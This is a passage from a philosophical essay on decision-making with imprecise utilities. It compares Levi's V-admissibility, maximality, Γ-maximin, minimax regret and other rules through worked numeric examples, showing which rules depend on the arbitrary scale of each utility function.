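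To see how a compromise can fail, suppose that Ann has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and gives a middling prize a utility of 0.8, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the best prize. Bob's numbers are both 0.2. They can choose between two lotteries:

- X offers a 50% chance of a ticket that pays the middling prize if it rains, and a 10% chance of the best prize.
- Y offers a 25% chance of a ticket that pays the best prize if it rains, and a 25% chance of the middling prize.

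| Credence in rain | Utility of the middling prize | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Ann) | 0.8 (Ann) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 (Bob) | 0.2 (Bob) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 (average) | 0.5 (average) | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 (Ann) | 0.2 (Bob) | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Ann and Bob both prefer X, but someone with their average credence and average utility would prefer Y, and so would someone with Ann's beliefs and Bob's values. If a single agent had both credences in one set and both utility functions in another, Levi's rule would therefore make Y admissible. This is reasonable if the agent's beliefs and values are imprecise for unrelated reasons, since no credence is then tied to a particular utility function. It would be a mistake if the sets were supposed to represent what Ann and Bob have in common.

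Mennen's agent avoids this difficulty because it knows the chances in L exactly. If an option is better under both u1 and u2, it is also better under every weighted average of them, whatever value w takes in its interval.

### Preferences as desirable gambles

*Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2017) proves that a coherent set of incomplete preferences is equivalent to a coherent set of desirable gambles if one outcome is worse than all the others.

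In Mennen's example, A is the worst outcome. We can write an option as its chances of B and C, and the remaining chance goes to A. Getting B for certain is (1, 0) and L is (0, 0.2). Exchanging B for L is the difference, (−1, 0.2), which is like giving up 100 lottery tickets for B in return for 20 tickets for C. The agent prefers L to B if this exchange is in its set of desirable gambles. The four coherence conditions are the same as before. For example, partial gain makes extra tickets for C desirable if the agent gives up no tickets for B, because the extra tickets replace some of the chance of A.

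If C is worth r times as much as B, the exchange is worth −1 + 0.2r. For k between 0.2 and 1, r is between 3.33 and 6, and the exchange is worth between −0.33 and +0.2. This range includes both losses and gains, so neither the exchange nor its opposite is desirable.

Zaffalon and Miranda treat utilities formally as probabilities. Rescaling the values of B and C so that they add up to 1 gives 3/13 and 10/13 at one end of the interval, and 1/7 and 6/7 at the other. As Jacques Drèze had already pointed out in 1971, these numbers obey the laws of probability and differ only in their interpretation. The rescaling is a normalization, but it doesn't affect the agent's preferences, because unanimity doesn't average the functions. If the agent did average the rescaled u1 and u2 equally, k would be 3/11.

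This formal parallel also clarifies state independence, the assumption that an outcome has the same value whatever else is true. An umbrella violates this assumption because it is worth more when it rains. When preferences are complete, state independence has the same form as independence between two random quantities. When preferences are incomplete, the traditional axioms amount to pairing every probability function in a set of probabilities with every utility function in a set of utilities, as Levi's rule does.

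Zaffalon and Miranda suggest weaker versions, which they consider more realistic. In these, the agent keeps the same set of utility functions after learning the state of the world, but different members of the set may apply in different states. Suppose the agent will exchange B for L if a fair coin lands heads, and L for B if it lands tails. Under any single utility function, the two exchanges cancel out and the plan is worth zero. In the weaker versions, a function that favors B may apply after heads and one that favors L after tails, or the reverse, so the plan may be worth less or more than zero.

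The traditional assumption looks right for an agent that has one utility function but doesn't know which, because a coin toss won't change what the agent wants. The weaker versions are easier to defend if the agent's values are indeterminate.

### Carr's imprecise theories

So far each utility function has been precise, and only the comparison between them has been imprecise. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr considers an agent that is unsure which of several moral theories is true, where the theories themselves may be imprecise. Her hard problem is how to weigh a theory that gives exact values against one that only ranks the options. (The easy problem is finding a common scale for two theories that both give exact values.)

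Carr doubts that a theory that only ranks options could be credible. Suppose someone can give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give it $4,999, or bomb a school. Such a theory can rank these options correctly, but it can't imply that bombing the school is much worse than giving $4,999, while giving $4,999 is only slightly worse than giving $5,000. She finds it more plausible that some theories contain partial information about how much better one option is than another.

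Her model represents a theory of this kind with a set of functions, which she calls imprecise choiceworthiness ("choiceworthiness" is her general term for utility or moral value). The spread among the functions represents indeterminacy, not uncertainty, much as Chile's latitude is a range from 17 to 56 degrees south.

Even a precise theory has many functions, because its units are arbitrary. A theory is imprecise when its functions don't all give the same value for every ratio of differences. An agent that changes the units of an imprecise theory must rescale the whole set of functions together.

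### Which members belong together

Carr's central example has two imprecise theories, T1 and T2, each with a credence of 1/2 and two functions, x and y. The agent can choose between two options, G and H. These values produce her results:

| Function | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| T1, x | 5 | 1 |
| T1, y | 0 | 2 |
| T2, x | 4 | 1 |
| T2, y | 0 | 2 |

To calculate an expected value, the agent has to combine a function from T1 with a function from T2. It could match x with x and y with y, or it could match x with y and y with x:

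| Pairing | Functions combined | Expected value of G | Expected value of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| like with like | T1's x, T2's x | 4.5 | 1 |
| | T1's y, T2's y | 0 | 2 |
| crosswise | T1's x, T2's y | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| | T1's y, T2's x | 2 | 1.5 |

If the agent pairs like with like, G and H are both V-admissible. If it pairs the functions crosswise, G is better in both pairs, so H is not V-admissible. The theories and the credences are the same in both cases. Finding a common scale for T1 and T2 wouldn't help, because the example already assumes one.

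Carr treats each theory's set as a committee, like a credal set, and asks why a member of one committee should correspond to a particular member of another when at most one of the theories is true. She worries that the choice of pairing gives weight to a feature of the model that has no counterpart in morality.

The agent would lose information, as it did with the urns, if it avoided pairing by considering only the highest and lowest value that each theory gives an option. Carr imagines someone torn between a Taiwanese restaurant, worth 3 or 1, and an Indian one, worth 1 or 3. A $1 discount makes the Taiwanese restaurant definitely better than it was, but not definitely better than the Indian one. Without the discount, the two restaurants have the same range, so a rule that uses only ranges can't distinguish these two comparisons.

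Another response, which Carr calls Maximalism, includes every pairing. All four combinations in the table then count, and H is admissible again because it is better when the agent combines the two y functions. The agent no longer has to choose a pairing arbitrarily and can apply any of the usual decision rules for sets.

However, Maximalism ignores real connections between theories. Suppose two theories assign the same imprecise value to self-realization, but only the first assigns value to happiness. An outcome with some of each should definitely have more value under the first theory. But Maximalism also allows self-realization to have a low value under the first theory and a high value under the second, which makes the comparison indeterminate.

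This can change what the agent may do. In another of Carr's examples, one theory values happiness and generosity, while the other values happiness and frugality. The agent is choosing between a small gift that shows some of both virtues and an alternative that shows neither but produces slightly more happiness. Suppose the gift is worth 1 or 4 under each theory, and the alternative is worth 2. If the gift is worth 4 under one theory whenever it is worth 1 under the other, its expected value is always 2.5, and the agent should give it. Maximalism adds a combination in which the gift is worth 1 under both theories, which makes the alternative admissible. Carr objects that this treats both virtues as worthless, although the agent is certain that one of them matters.

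An agent may not know which pairings are right. If it includes every pairing it can't rule out, it mistakes its ignorance for indeterminacy in morality, and adding a single pairing can make a forbidden option permissible. Carr therefore suggests extending her earlier proposal, in which the agent considers the value of each option under whichever theory is correct. The agent would spread its credence over hypotheses such as "G is indeterminate in this way" and "G is indeterminate but definitely worse than that". These hypotheses are defined in relation to each other, so the pairing is part of what they mean. Carr says the improvement is conceptual rather than technical. Turning two existing theories into such hypotheses still requires a reason to relate them one way rather than another. Aboodi made the same complaint about the earlier proposal.

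### Precise theories with an imprecise comparison

At the end of the paper, Carr considers two theories that are each precise but only imprecisely comparable. The theories rank two options in opposite orders, and it is indeterminate which theory gives the options higher values. For each theory, the set then contains several functions that differ only in scale. Mennen's agent is in this position. One member of its set combines u1 with 0.2 × u2, another combines u1 with u2, and the rest lie between them.

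Maximalism would not help this agent. Rescaling u1 or u2 doesn't change the preferences it represents, so including every pairing would allow k to be any positive number. To get more guidance, the agent has to limit the pairings by setting bounds on k.

If k is indeterminate, the agent also has a good reason not to average over it, since a credence that k is 0.4 would not correspond to any fact. If k has a true value that the agent doesn't know, the case for a set is weaker and rests on the evidential argument for imprecise credences.

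### Are the bounds as arbitrary as a point?

An agent that can't justify k = 0.6 may also be unable to justify an interval from exactly 0.2 to exactly 1. These bounds come from holding either C or B fixed, and other reference points are possible. In the LessWrong discussion *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, one participant suggests asking how much money the agent would pay for an outcome under each hypothesis. Another replies that this only normalizes on the dollar. The first then proposes effort, and ultimately pleasure and pain, as a common unit. The agent could calculate k from each reference point it considers reasonable and use the results to set the interval, but it would still have to decide which reference points to include.

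The equal-variance rule, for example, gave k a value of about 0.18, just outside the interval. If the interval included that value, the lottery would be definitely better only when the chance of C exceeded 31%, rather than 30%, so leaving it out makes little difference here. But the value such a rule gives depends on the list of outcomes, and the interval might become much wider if the agent had to include every value that some list could produce.

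The interval's bounds are somewhat arbitrary, but changing them matters less than changing a single value of k. Raising a single value from 0.55 to 0.65 reverses the agent's preference from B over L to L over B. Moving the ends of an interval can turn a preference into incomparability, or the reverse, but it can't reverse a preference as long as the old and new intervals overlap, because any value they share would have to favor each option over the other.

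Weirich offers another reply, arguing that when a utility is imprecise, its numerical representation is indeterminate but the attitude itself is not. On this view, the ends of the interval needn't correspond to sharp boundaries in what the agent wants. That makes them easier to accept as part of a model, but it also means the agent shouldn't put much trust in a verdict that depends on their exact positions.

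The post *A fungibility theorem* argues for settling on one set of weights, which here would mean picking a single value of k. It considers someone who cares about several things, such as their own welfare, other people's welfare and the survival of civilization, and who can choose at random between policies. Unless their present policy already maximizes some weighted sum of these values, they could adopt weights that would give them more of everything they care about. A commenter on the post replies that different sets of available options may call for different weights, so someone who always avoids choices that are worse on every count need not be using one fixed weighting. The theorem also doesn't determine which weights to use. It supports describing a whole policy with some k, but gives Mennen's agent no reason to prefer a k of 1 to a k of 0.2.

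### How much guidance is left

Wide bounds can leave the agent with very little guidance. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, an agent thinks it equally likely that a human life is worth the same as a chicken's or a million times as much. On average, a human is worth about two chickens if the human life is the unit, or about 500,000 if the chicken's life is. An agent that kept every scale between these two would have no preference between saving one human and saving a thousand chickens.

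Carr accepts that her approach would be extremely permissive about theories that only rank options. It would usually forbid an option only if some alternative was at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. If that seems too permissive in a particular case, she thinks either the decision rule is wrong or the theories contain more information than a ranking. She suspects the theories will often contain more information, as the example of bombing a school suggests.

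With moderate bounds, the set can be quite informative. In Tomasik's elephant example, k was 1 with the human's pain as the unit and 4 with the elephants' pain as the unit. Suppose the agent keeps the whole interval from 1 to 4 and can help either the human or some number of elephants:

| Elephants | Helping them is better if | With k from 1 to 4 | With any positive k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | help the human | help the human |
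| 2 | k is below 2 | incomparable | incomparable |
| 3 | k is below 8 | help the elephants | incomparable |
| 4 | always | help the elephants | help the elephants |

The interval gives an answer for every number of elephants except the number in the original puzzle. Even without any comparison between the two views, the agent has an answer for one elephant and for four or more.

Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) make a similar case for incomplete rankings in public policy. They argue that completeness is often too demanding in practice, for instance when people disagree about how much inequality matters in climate policy or a pandemic. Their axioms yield a set of evaluation functions that all satisfy certain principles about transfers from richer to poorer people. Policymakers can act on the rankings that all the functions share without first settling how much inequality matters.

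This doesn't help someone who has to choose between the human and exactly two elephants. The interval gives her no reason to prefer either, and doing nothing would be worse under both views. Levi would say that she may rationally help either, even though she hasn't resolved the conflict between the views. If that seems too lenient when so much is at stake, she needs a decision rule that goes beyond unanimity.

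## Decision rules for sets, and which of them depend on scale

Mennen's agent has no preference between B and L, but it still has to choose. Most decision rules for sets began as rules for sets of probability distributions, where the agent has one utility function and only its beliefs are imprecise, so all the expected values are in the same unit. When the set contains utility functions, each has its own arbitrary unit, and some of the rules give different answers if the agent changes those units.

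A third option, M, helps to tell the rules apart. It is a lottery with a 45% chance of A, a 45% chance of B and a 10% chance of C. The agent keeps the interval for k from 0.2 to 1, so w, the weight on u2, runs from 1/6 to 1/2. With A at 0 and B at 1, C is worth 2 + 8w, and the three options have these expected values under the two end members:

| Option | w = 1/6 | w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 |
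| L | 0.667 | 1.2 |
| M | 0.783 | 1.05 |

M ranks second at both ends of the interval but last near the middle. For example, when C is worth 5, B and L are both worth 1 and M is worth 0.95.

One can test whether a rule depends on scale by multiplying all the utilities in one member by a positive number and leaving the other members alone. This doesn't change any member's ranking of the options. If the rule's result changes, it depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The figures for B, L and M in this test are new calculations from the rules' formulas.

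### E-admissibility and maximality

E-admissibility permits an option if at least one member ranks it best. Let Eₘ(X) be the expected utility of option X under member m. Then X is permissible if

there is a member m such that, for every option Y, Eₘ(X) ≥ Eₘ(Y).

*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits this criterion to Levi, whose V-admissibility applies the same rule to utility functions. B and L pass, as before, but M fails because no member of the set ranks it best.

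Maximality permits an option if no single alternative beats it according to every member:

for every option Y, there is a member m such that Eₘ(X) ≥ Eₘ(Y).

The two conditions differ only in the order of "there is a member" and "for every option". As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out, maximality allows a different member for each alternative. M is better than B when w = 1/2 (1.05 against 1) and than L when w = 1/6 (0.783 against 0.667). Neither B nor L beats M under every member, so maximality permits all three options.

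M is permissible only because the agent can't toss a coin. A fair coin toss between B and L is worth 0.833 when w = 1/6 and 1.1 when w = 1/2, so it beats M by 0.05 under both members. The toss gives a 50% chance of B, a 10% chance of C and a 40% chance of A, which is M with five percentage points moved from A to B. Since every member prefers B to A, every member prefers the toss to M, and this follows without knowing the utilities.

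Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives a similar example with imprecise beliefs. A coin has a probability of heads between 28% and 70%. The agent can choose among several bets, including one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and one that pays 2.35 either way. For every probability of heads in the range, some bet has a higher expected payoff than the sure 2.35, but no single bet does for all of them. The sure payoff is therefore maximal but not E-admissible. If the agent randomizes, taking the first bet with a 20% chance and the second with an 80% chance, its expected payoff is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is higher than 2.35 for every probability of heads.

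As Troffaes explains, every E-admissible option is maximal, and the two rules agree when there are only two options. They also agree when the agent can choose any mixture of its options.

This last result assumes that the agent's set has no gaps. If the set contained only its two end members, w = 1/6 and w = 1/2, maximality would permit the coin toss between B and L, because no other mixture beats it under both. But the coin toss would not be V-admissible, since B is better when w = 1/6 and L is better when w = 1/2. If the set contains the whole interval, the coin toss is V-admissible, because it ties with B and L for best under the member that makes C worth 5.

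Both rules pass the rescaling test because they use only the order of the figures within each column of the table. Doubling every figure in one column, or adding a constant to each, leaves that order unchanged.

### Axioms for the two rules

In Troffaes's description of Walley's argument for maximality, an agent strictly prefers X to Y if it would pay something to have X instead of Y. An option is maximal if the agent would not pay to replace it with any alternative. The axioms are the four coherence conditions on desirable gambles, which include scaling and combination. Since only the sign of an exchange's value matters, the rule needs no common unit across members of the set.

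Sen reached the same rule from the theory of incomplete rankings. He distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any of them. He illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. Neither haystack was optimal, but both were maximal, and either would have been better than starving. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr calls Sen's rule "intersection maximization".

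Levi's reason for the stricter rule is that an agent with unresolved conflicts may act on any resolution it hasn't ruled out. Each member of the set is one such resolution. Someone who chooses M isn't acting on any of them, because B or L is better than M under every resolution.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each rule, stated in terms of which options an agent rejects from each list. The mixing property is the condition that matters for M, and it also appears in *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019). It requires an agent that would reject an option when mixtures are available to reject it when they aren't. E-admissibility has this property, but maximality lacks it because an agent using maximality rejects M only when it can toss a coin.

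Maximality is simpler to apply than E-admissibility because an agent can work out which options are permissible by comparing them two at a time. Pairwise comparison is not enough for E-admissibility, which permits M in a choice between M and B, and in a choice between M and L, but not when all three are available.

The case against M seems strong for Mennen's agent. M is a lottery, so an agent willing to choose it can hardly object to lotteries in general, and the coin toss is a better lottery on every account of what the agent wants. The case is weaker for an agent that cannot randomize, or that is choosing between sure outcomes and wants a compromise.

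Either rule may leave the agent with several permissible options. Williamson thinks that this kind of incomparability leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the ability to represent incomparable options is one of the reasons for using sets in the first place. An agent that may choose either B or L can also use some other consideration to decide. Levi, for instance, allows a second test among the admissible options, such as comparing their worst possible outcomes. B is certain to produce B, while L may produce A, so this test selects B. It doesn't depend on scale, because all the members rank B above A. (Caprice and other rules for sequences of choices restrict the agent further.)

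### Γ-maximin

The remaining rules compare numbers across members. Statisticians traditionally use the letter Γ for a set of priors, and Γ-maximin tells the agent to choose the option whose lower expectation is highest:

choose X to maximize the minimum of Eₘ(X) over all members m.

With B fixed at 1, the lower expectations are 1 for B, 0.783 for M and 0.667 for L, so the agent should choose B. Now suppose the agent rescales each member so that C is worth 1. It divides the values by 3.33 when w = 1/6 and by 6 when w = 1/2:

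| Option | B fixed at 1: w = 1/6 | w = 1/2 | Lowest | C fixed at 1: w = 1/6 | w = 1/2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| L | 0.667 | 1.2 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** |
| M | 0.783 | 1.05 | 0.783 | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The agent should now choose L, and the whole ranking has reversed. The two-envelope contradiction arises again, even though the agent kept its set of scales and never averaged over them.

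When B is the unit, it has the same value under every member of the set, so its lower and upper expectations are equal. When C is the unit, the same is true of L, because a 20% chance of C is always worth 0.2. Γ-maximin therefore favors the option whose value is fixed by the choice of unit. The argument for swapping envelopes has a similar flaw, since it treats the player's own amount as fixed and lets only the other amount vary.

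The agent can get both answers without changing its reference outcome. Suppose it keeps B at 1 under both u1 and u2 but doesn't divide the weights by their sum. If it leaves u1 unchanged and multiplies u2 by k, the lower expectations are 0.6 for B, 0.47 for M and 0.4 for L. If it leaves u2 unchanged and multiplies u1 by 1/k, they are 1 for B, 1.05 for M and 1.2 for L. The same two choices gave conflicting results when the agent averaged over k.

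On some scales, Γ-maximin selects M. If the agent starts from the values with B fixed at 1 and multiplies the w = 1/2 column by 0.7, the lower expectations become 0.7 for B, 0.667 for L and 0.735 for M. Γ-maximin can therefore recommend any of the three options, including one that no member ranks best. The choice also depends on the zero points. Subtracting 0.5 from the original w = 1/2 column reduces the lower expectations of B and M to 0.5 and 0.55 but leaves that of L at 0.667, so the rule selects L.

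None of this is a problem for an agent with imprecise beliefs and one utility function. Changing the unit of utility multiplies every expected utility, under every distribution, by the same factor, so the order of the lower expectations stays the same. Γ-maximin also gives a definite answer for a set of utility functions that share a scale, but the preferences of Mennen's agent don't determine a shared scale.

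### The axioms behind Γ-maximin

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived Γ-maximin from axioms about preferences between options whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. The main ones are:

- The agent's ranking of options is complete and transitive.
- If X's outcome is at least as good as Y's in every state, X is at least as good as Y.
- Mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better (certainty independence).
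- If the agent is indifferent between two options, it doesn't consider a mixture of them worse than either (uncertainty aversion).

These, together with a continuity axiom and the assumption that the agent isn't indifferent between everything, imply that the agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility across that set.

The axiom about mixing is weaker than the usual independence axiom, which covers mixtures with any third option. The urn of 100 marbles, 70 of them blue or yellow, shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the usual axiom. The bets on blue and yellow each have a lower expectation of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 35 cents under every distribution, half that of the bet on both colours. An agent that follows Γ-maximin is therefore indifferent between the two bets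 but prefers the coin toss to either. Uncertainty aversion allows this preference, which the usual axiom rules out.

These axioms are difficult to apply to an agent that doesn't know its own utility function. Certainty independence gives a special role to sure outcomes because their utility is the same under every probability distribution. But when the set contains utility functions, even a sure outcome can have different values under different members. B or C has a constant value only if the agent has chosen it as the unit, so the agent has to fix a scale before it can tell which options the axiom covers.

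An agent might have a good reason to choose a particular outcome as the sure one. For example, someone who knows how bad her own pain is, and is unsure only how an elephant's compares, could choose her own pain. Γ-maximin would then be a cautious way to handle the remaining uncertainty. Without such a reason, the rule is cautious only relative to an arbitrary unit.

### Lowest expectations and expected lowest values

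An agent unsure which of several imprecise theories is true can "assume the worst" in two ways. It can calculate an option's expected value under each combination of the theories' functions and take the lowest result, as Γ-maximin does. Or it can take the lowest value that each theory gives the option and average those values.

Carr gives a test case in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* that separates the two. The agent gives equal credence to two theories and can choose between two options, here called R and S. Function x assigns values under both theories, and so does function y:

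| Option | Function | Value if theory 1 is true | Value if theory 2 is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | x | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| R | y | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| S | x | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| S | y | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The lowest expectation is 5 for R and 6 for S, so Γ-maximin selects S. R's lowest value is 4 under theory 1 and 2 under theory 2, for an average of 3. S's lowest values are 0 and 4, for an average of 2, so an agent that averages the lowest values should choose R.

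Averaging the lowest values avoids having to pair functions from different theories, but it makes the agent more pessimistic than any of the combinations it started with. R gets its low value of 4 only under function y and its low value of 2 only under function x, so no single function gives R an expected value of 3.

Neither method passes the rescaling test. Halving all the values under function x makes the lowest expectation 4 for R and 3 for S, so Γ-maximin switches to R. Tripling them instead makes the average of the lowest values 5 for R and 6 for S, so the averaging method switches to S.

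### Γ-maximax and Hurwicz's rule

An optimist could use Γ-maximax, which selects the option with the highest upper expectation. With B fixed at 1, that option is L, at 1.2. With C fixed at 1, it is B, at 0.3. Γ-maximin selects the opposite option in each case, but under both rules the choice depends on whether B or C is fixed at 1.

A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of the two extremes. The agent chooses a pessimism factor ρ between 0 and 1, then maximizes

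ρ × (lower expectation of X) + (1 − ρ) × (upper expectation of X).

Setting ρ to 1 gives Γ-maximin, and setting it to 0 gives Γ-maximax. With B fixed at 1, B scores 1, L scores 1.2 − 0.533ρ and M scores 1.05 − 0.267ρ, so the agent should choose L when ρ is below 3/8 and B when it is above. With C fixed at 1, the agent should choose B when ρ is below 3/4 and L when it is above.

An agent with ρ = 1/2 would therefore choose B in either case, but a moderate degree of pessimism doesn't solve the problem, because the choice can change on other scales. If the agent fixes B at 1 and then doubles the w = 1/2 column, the scores are 1.5 for B, 1.533 for L and 1.442 for M, so the agent chooses L.

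### Interval dominance

Interval dominance, which Benétreau-Dupin preferred to unanimity, rejects an option only if the option's upper expectation is below some alternative's lower expectation. It permits B, L and M whether B or C is the unit. No rescaling could change this, because maximality permits all three on any scale, and interval dominance permits every option that maximality permits.

Interval dominance can still fail the rescaling test with other options. Take a lottery that gives a 90% chance of B and otherwise gives A. It is worse than getting B for certain under every utility function in the set, so maximality rejects it. With B fixed at 1, the lottery is worth 0.9, so interval dominance rejects it too. With C fixed at 1, the lottery is worth between 0.15 and 0.27. Interval dominance then permits it, because 0.27 is above 0.2, the highest lower expectation among the alternatives.

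Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick filter before applying a stricter rule. With 100 options, interval dominance requires 200 expectations, a lower and an upper one for each option, while maximality requires 9,900 pairwise comparisons. The filter never removes an option that maximality would permit, so it is safe even for an agent with no common scale. The choice of scale affects only how many of the options that maximality would reject pass the filter.

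### Minimax regret

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available. An option's regret under a member is the amount by which it falls short of whatever that member ranks best, and the agent should

choose X to minimize the maximum, over all members m, of [the highest Eₘ(Y) of any option Y] − Eₘ(X).

With a single member, this is the same as maximizing expected utility. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains why: the value of the best option is then a constant that the agent's choice can't affect. With several members, the value of the best option differs from one to another, so minimizing regret can lead to a different choice from maximizing the lower expectation. (That paper compares the agent with someone who knows the true state of the world. The formula above uses someone who knows only which member is correct.)

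*Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) applies the rule to five options whose payoffs depend on which of three states is true. The rule selects an option that pays 5, 4 or 3 and has a largest regret of 3. Three of the other options pay 6, 7 and 8 in their best states, but their largest regrets are 4, 4 and 6.

The table gives the regrets of Mennen's agent. It also shows what happens if the agent doubles the w = 1/2 values:

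| Option | Regret when w = 1/6 | Regret when w = 1/2 | Largest | Largest after doubling w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.2 | **0.2** | 0.4 |
| L | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| M | 0.217 | 0.15 | 0.217 | **0.3** |

With B fixed at 1, the agent should choose B. After doubling the w = 1/2 column, it should choose M. M has the smallest regret whenever the agent multiplies that column by a number between about 1.08 and 2.22. Above that range, it should choose L.

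The agent could make such a change without noticing. It originally divided each pair of weights on u1 and u2 by their sum, which did not affect its preferences. Without that step, B is worth 0.6 and 1 under the two end members, L 0.4 and 1.2, and M 0.47 and 1.05. The largest regrets are then 0.2 for B, 0.2 for L and 0.15 for M, so minimax regret selects M.

Adding a constant to a member doesn't affect regret, because regret uses differences. Minimax regret is therefore less arbitrary than Γ-maximin in one respect, because the agent needs to fix the scale of each member but not its zero point. With C fixed at 1, the largest regrets are 0.033 for B, 0.1 for L and 0.065 for M, so minimax regret again chooses B. The two natural units agree here only because neither happens to fall in the range where M wins.

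Nakharutai and colleagues prove that the option with the smallest worst regret is always maximal. It need not be V-admissible, and M is an example of one that isn't. Allowing mixtures rules M out but doesn't remove the dependence on scale. With B fixed at 1, the mixture with the smallest worst regret gives B probability 5/8 and L probability 3/8. After the doubling, B's probability falls to 5/11.

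Another weakness of minimax regret is that the comparison between two options can depend on which others are available. After the doubling, the agent would choose B over M if those were its only options, because B's largest regret would be 0.1 and M's would be 0.217. It would also choose L over M if those were its only options, because L's largest regret would be 0.117 and M's would be 0.3. Yet it chooses M when all three are available. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, warn that this kind of dependence could let somebody manipulate the decision by adding or removing an option.

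Nakharutai and colleagues also use regret to produce a shortlist. Maximality may permit every option, which doesn't help a person who has hundreds to look through. Their rule limits how many options it returns. In their example with five options, a limit of one returns the compromise that yields 5, 4 or 3. A limit of two leaves out the compromise and returns two options that are more extreme. Such a shortlist makes sense for an agent that can examine the options further, but its contents depend on scale, just as the single choice does.

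### Weighted and smooth rules

The agent could give each member a weight and maximize the weighted average of the expected utilities. With equal weights on the two end members and B fixed at 1, the averages are 1 for B, 0.933 for L and 0.917 for M. Doubling the w = 1/2 column changes them to 1.5 for B, 1.533 for L and 1.442 for M, so the agent chooses L instead of B.

Singh and colleagues note that an agent that averages probability distributions with fixed weights ends up acting on one precise distribution. In voting theory terms, that distribution is a dictator. Averaging utility functions with fixed weights likewise leaves the agent with one utility function. For example, equal weights with B fixed at 1 give the same preferences as the single member with w = 1/3. The agent is then back to choosing one value of k instead of using a set.

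Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung instead give each member of the set a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent minimizes the largest weighted regret. This is attractive for beliefs, because members that predicted the evidence badly can lose weight gradually instead of being either kept or dropped. For utility functions, though, doubling a member's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight, so only the product of the two matters, as with credences and scale factors.

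Smooth rules apply a curved function to each expected utility, then average the results. The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji developed such a model for imprecise beliefs. A curve that flattens as utility rises makes the agent averse to differences in expected utility between members, though less severely than Γ-maximin does. Suppose the agent gives the two end members equal weight and averages the square roots of the expected utilities. With B fixed at 1, B scores 1, L scores 0.956 and M scores 0.955. Multiplying the w = 1/2 column by 4 changes the scores to 1.5, 1.504 and 1.467, so the agent switches from B to L.

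There is one smooth rule that passes the rescaling test. If the agent averages logarithms, multiplying a member by a constant adds the same amount to every option's score and leaves the order unchanged. With equal weights, this is equivalent to choosing the option with the highest product of expected utilities:

| Option | Product with B fixed at 1 | Product with C fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.05 |
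| L | 0.667 × 1.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| M | 0.783 × 1.05 = 0.823 | 0.235 × 0.175 = 0.041 |

B wins both times, and the ratios between the products are the same. This is the Nash bargaining solution again, with the members as the parties and A as the disagreement point.

The rule depends on the zero point instead. Suppose the agent measures gains from some other outcome, worth −2 when w = 1/6 and 0 when w = 1/2, with B fixed at 1. B's product is then 3 × 1 = 3 and L's is 2.667 × 1.2 = 3.2, so the rule picks L. The rule also needs weights for the members, and it works only if every option is better than the zero point under every member. An agent with an obvious status quo might find choosing a zero point easier to accept than choosing units, but without one the choice of zero point is also arbitrary.

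### Completeness and scale

The rules that give a complete ranking all need some comparison between members that the members' own preferences don't supply. An extension of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Sen published in 1970, explains why. Suppose a rule has the following properties for any finite number of utility functions and at least three options:

- It ranks all the options completely and transitively.
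- If every function prefers X to Y, the rule ranks X above Y.
- The ranking of two options doesn't depend on the utilities of a third.
- Rescaling any function, or moving its zero point, makes no difference.

Sen showed that one function must then be a dictator, meaning that the rule follows all its strict preferences regardless of the other functions. An agent that wants to treat the functions in its set more equally must therefore give up at least one of the four properties. E-admissibility and maximality give up completeness. Γ-maximin, Hurwicz's rule and weighted averages depend on scale. Minimax regret depends on scale and on which other options are available, while the product rule depends on the zero point.

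| Rule | Verdict with B fixed at 1 | Complete ranking? | Dependence on each member's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility (V-admissibility) | B or L | no | none |
| Maximality | B, L or M | no | none |
| Interval dominance | B, L or M | no | yes, though not for these three options |
| Γ-maximin | B | yes | yes: L with C fixed at 1 |
| Γ-maximax | L | yes | yes: B with C fixed at 1 |
| Hurwicz's rule | L if ρ is below 3/8, B if above | yes | yes: the threshold moves to 3/4, and B and L trade places, with C fixed at 1 |
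| Minimax regret | B | yes, for a given list of options | yes: M if the w = 1/2 values double |
| Average with equal weights | B | yes | yes: L if the w = 1/2 values double |
| Average of square roots | B | yes | yes: L if the w = 1/2 values are multiplied by 4 |
| Product of gains over A | B | yes | none, but it depends on the zero point |

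## Sequences of choices and new evidence

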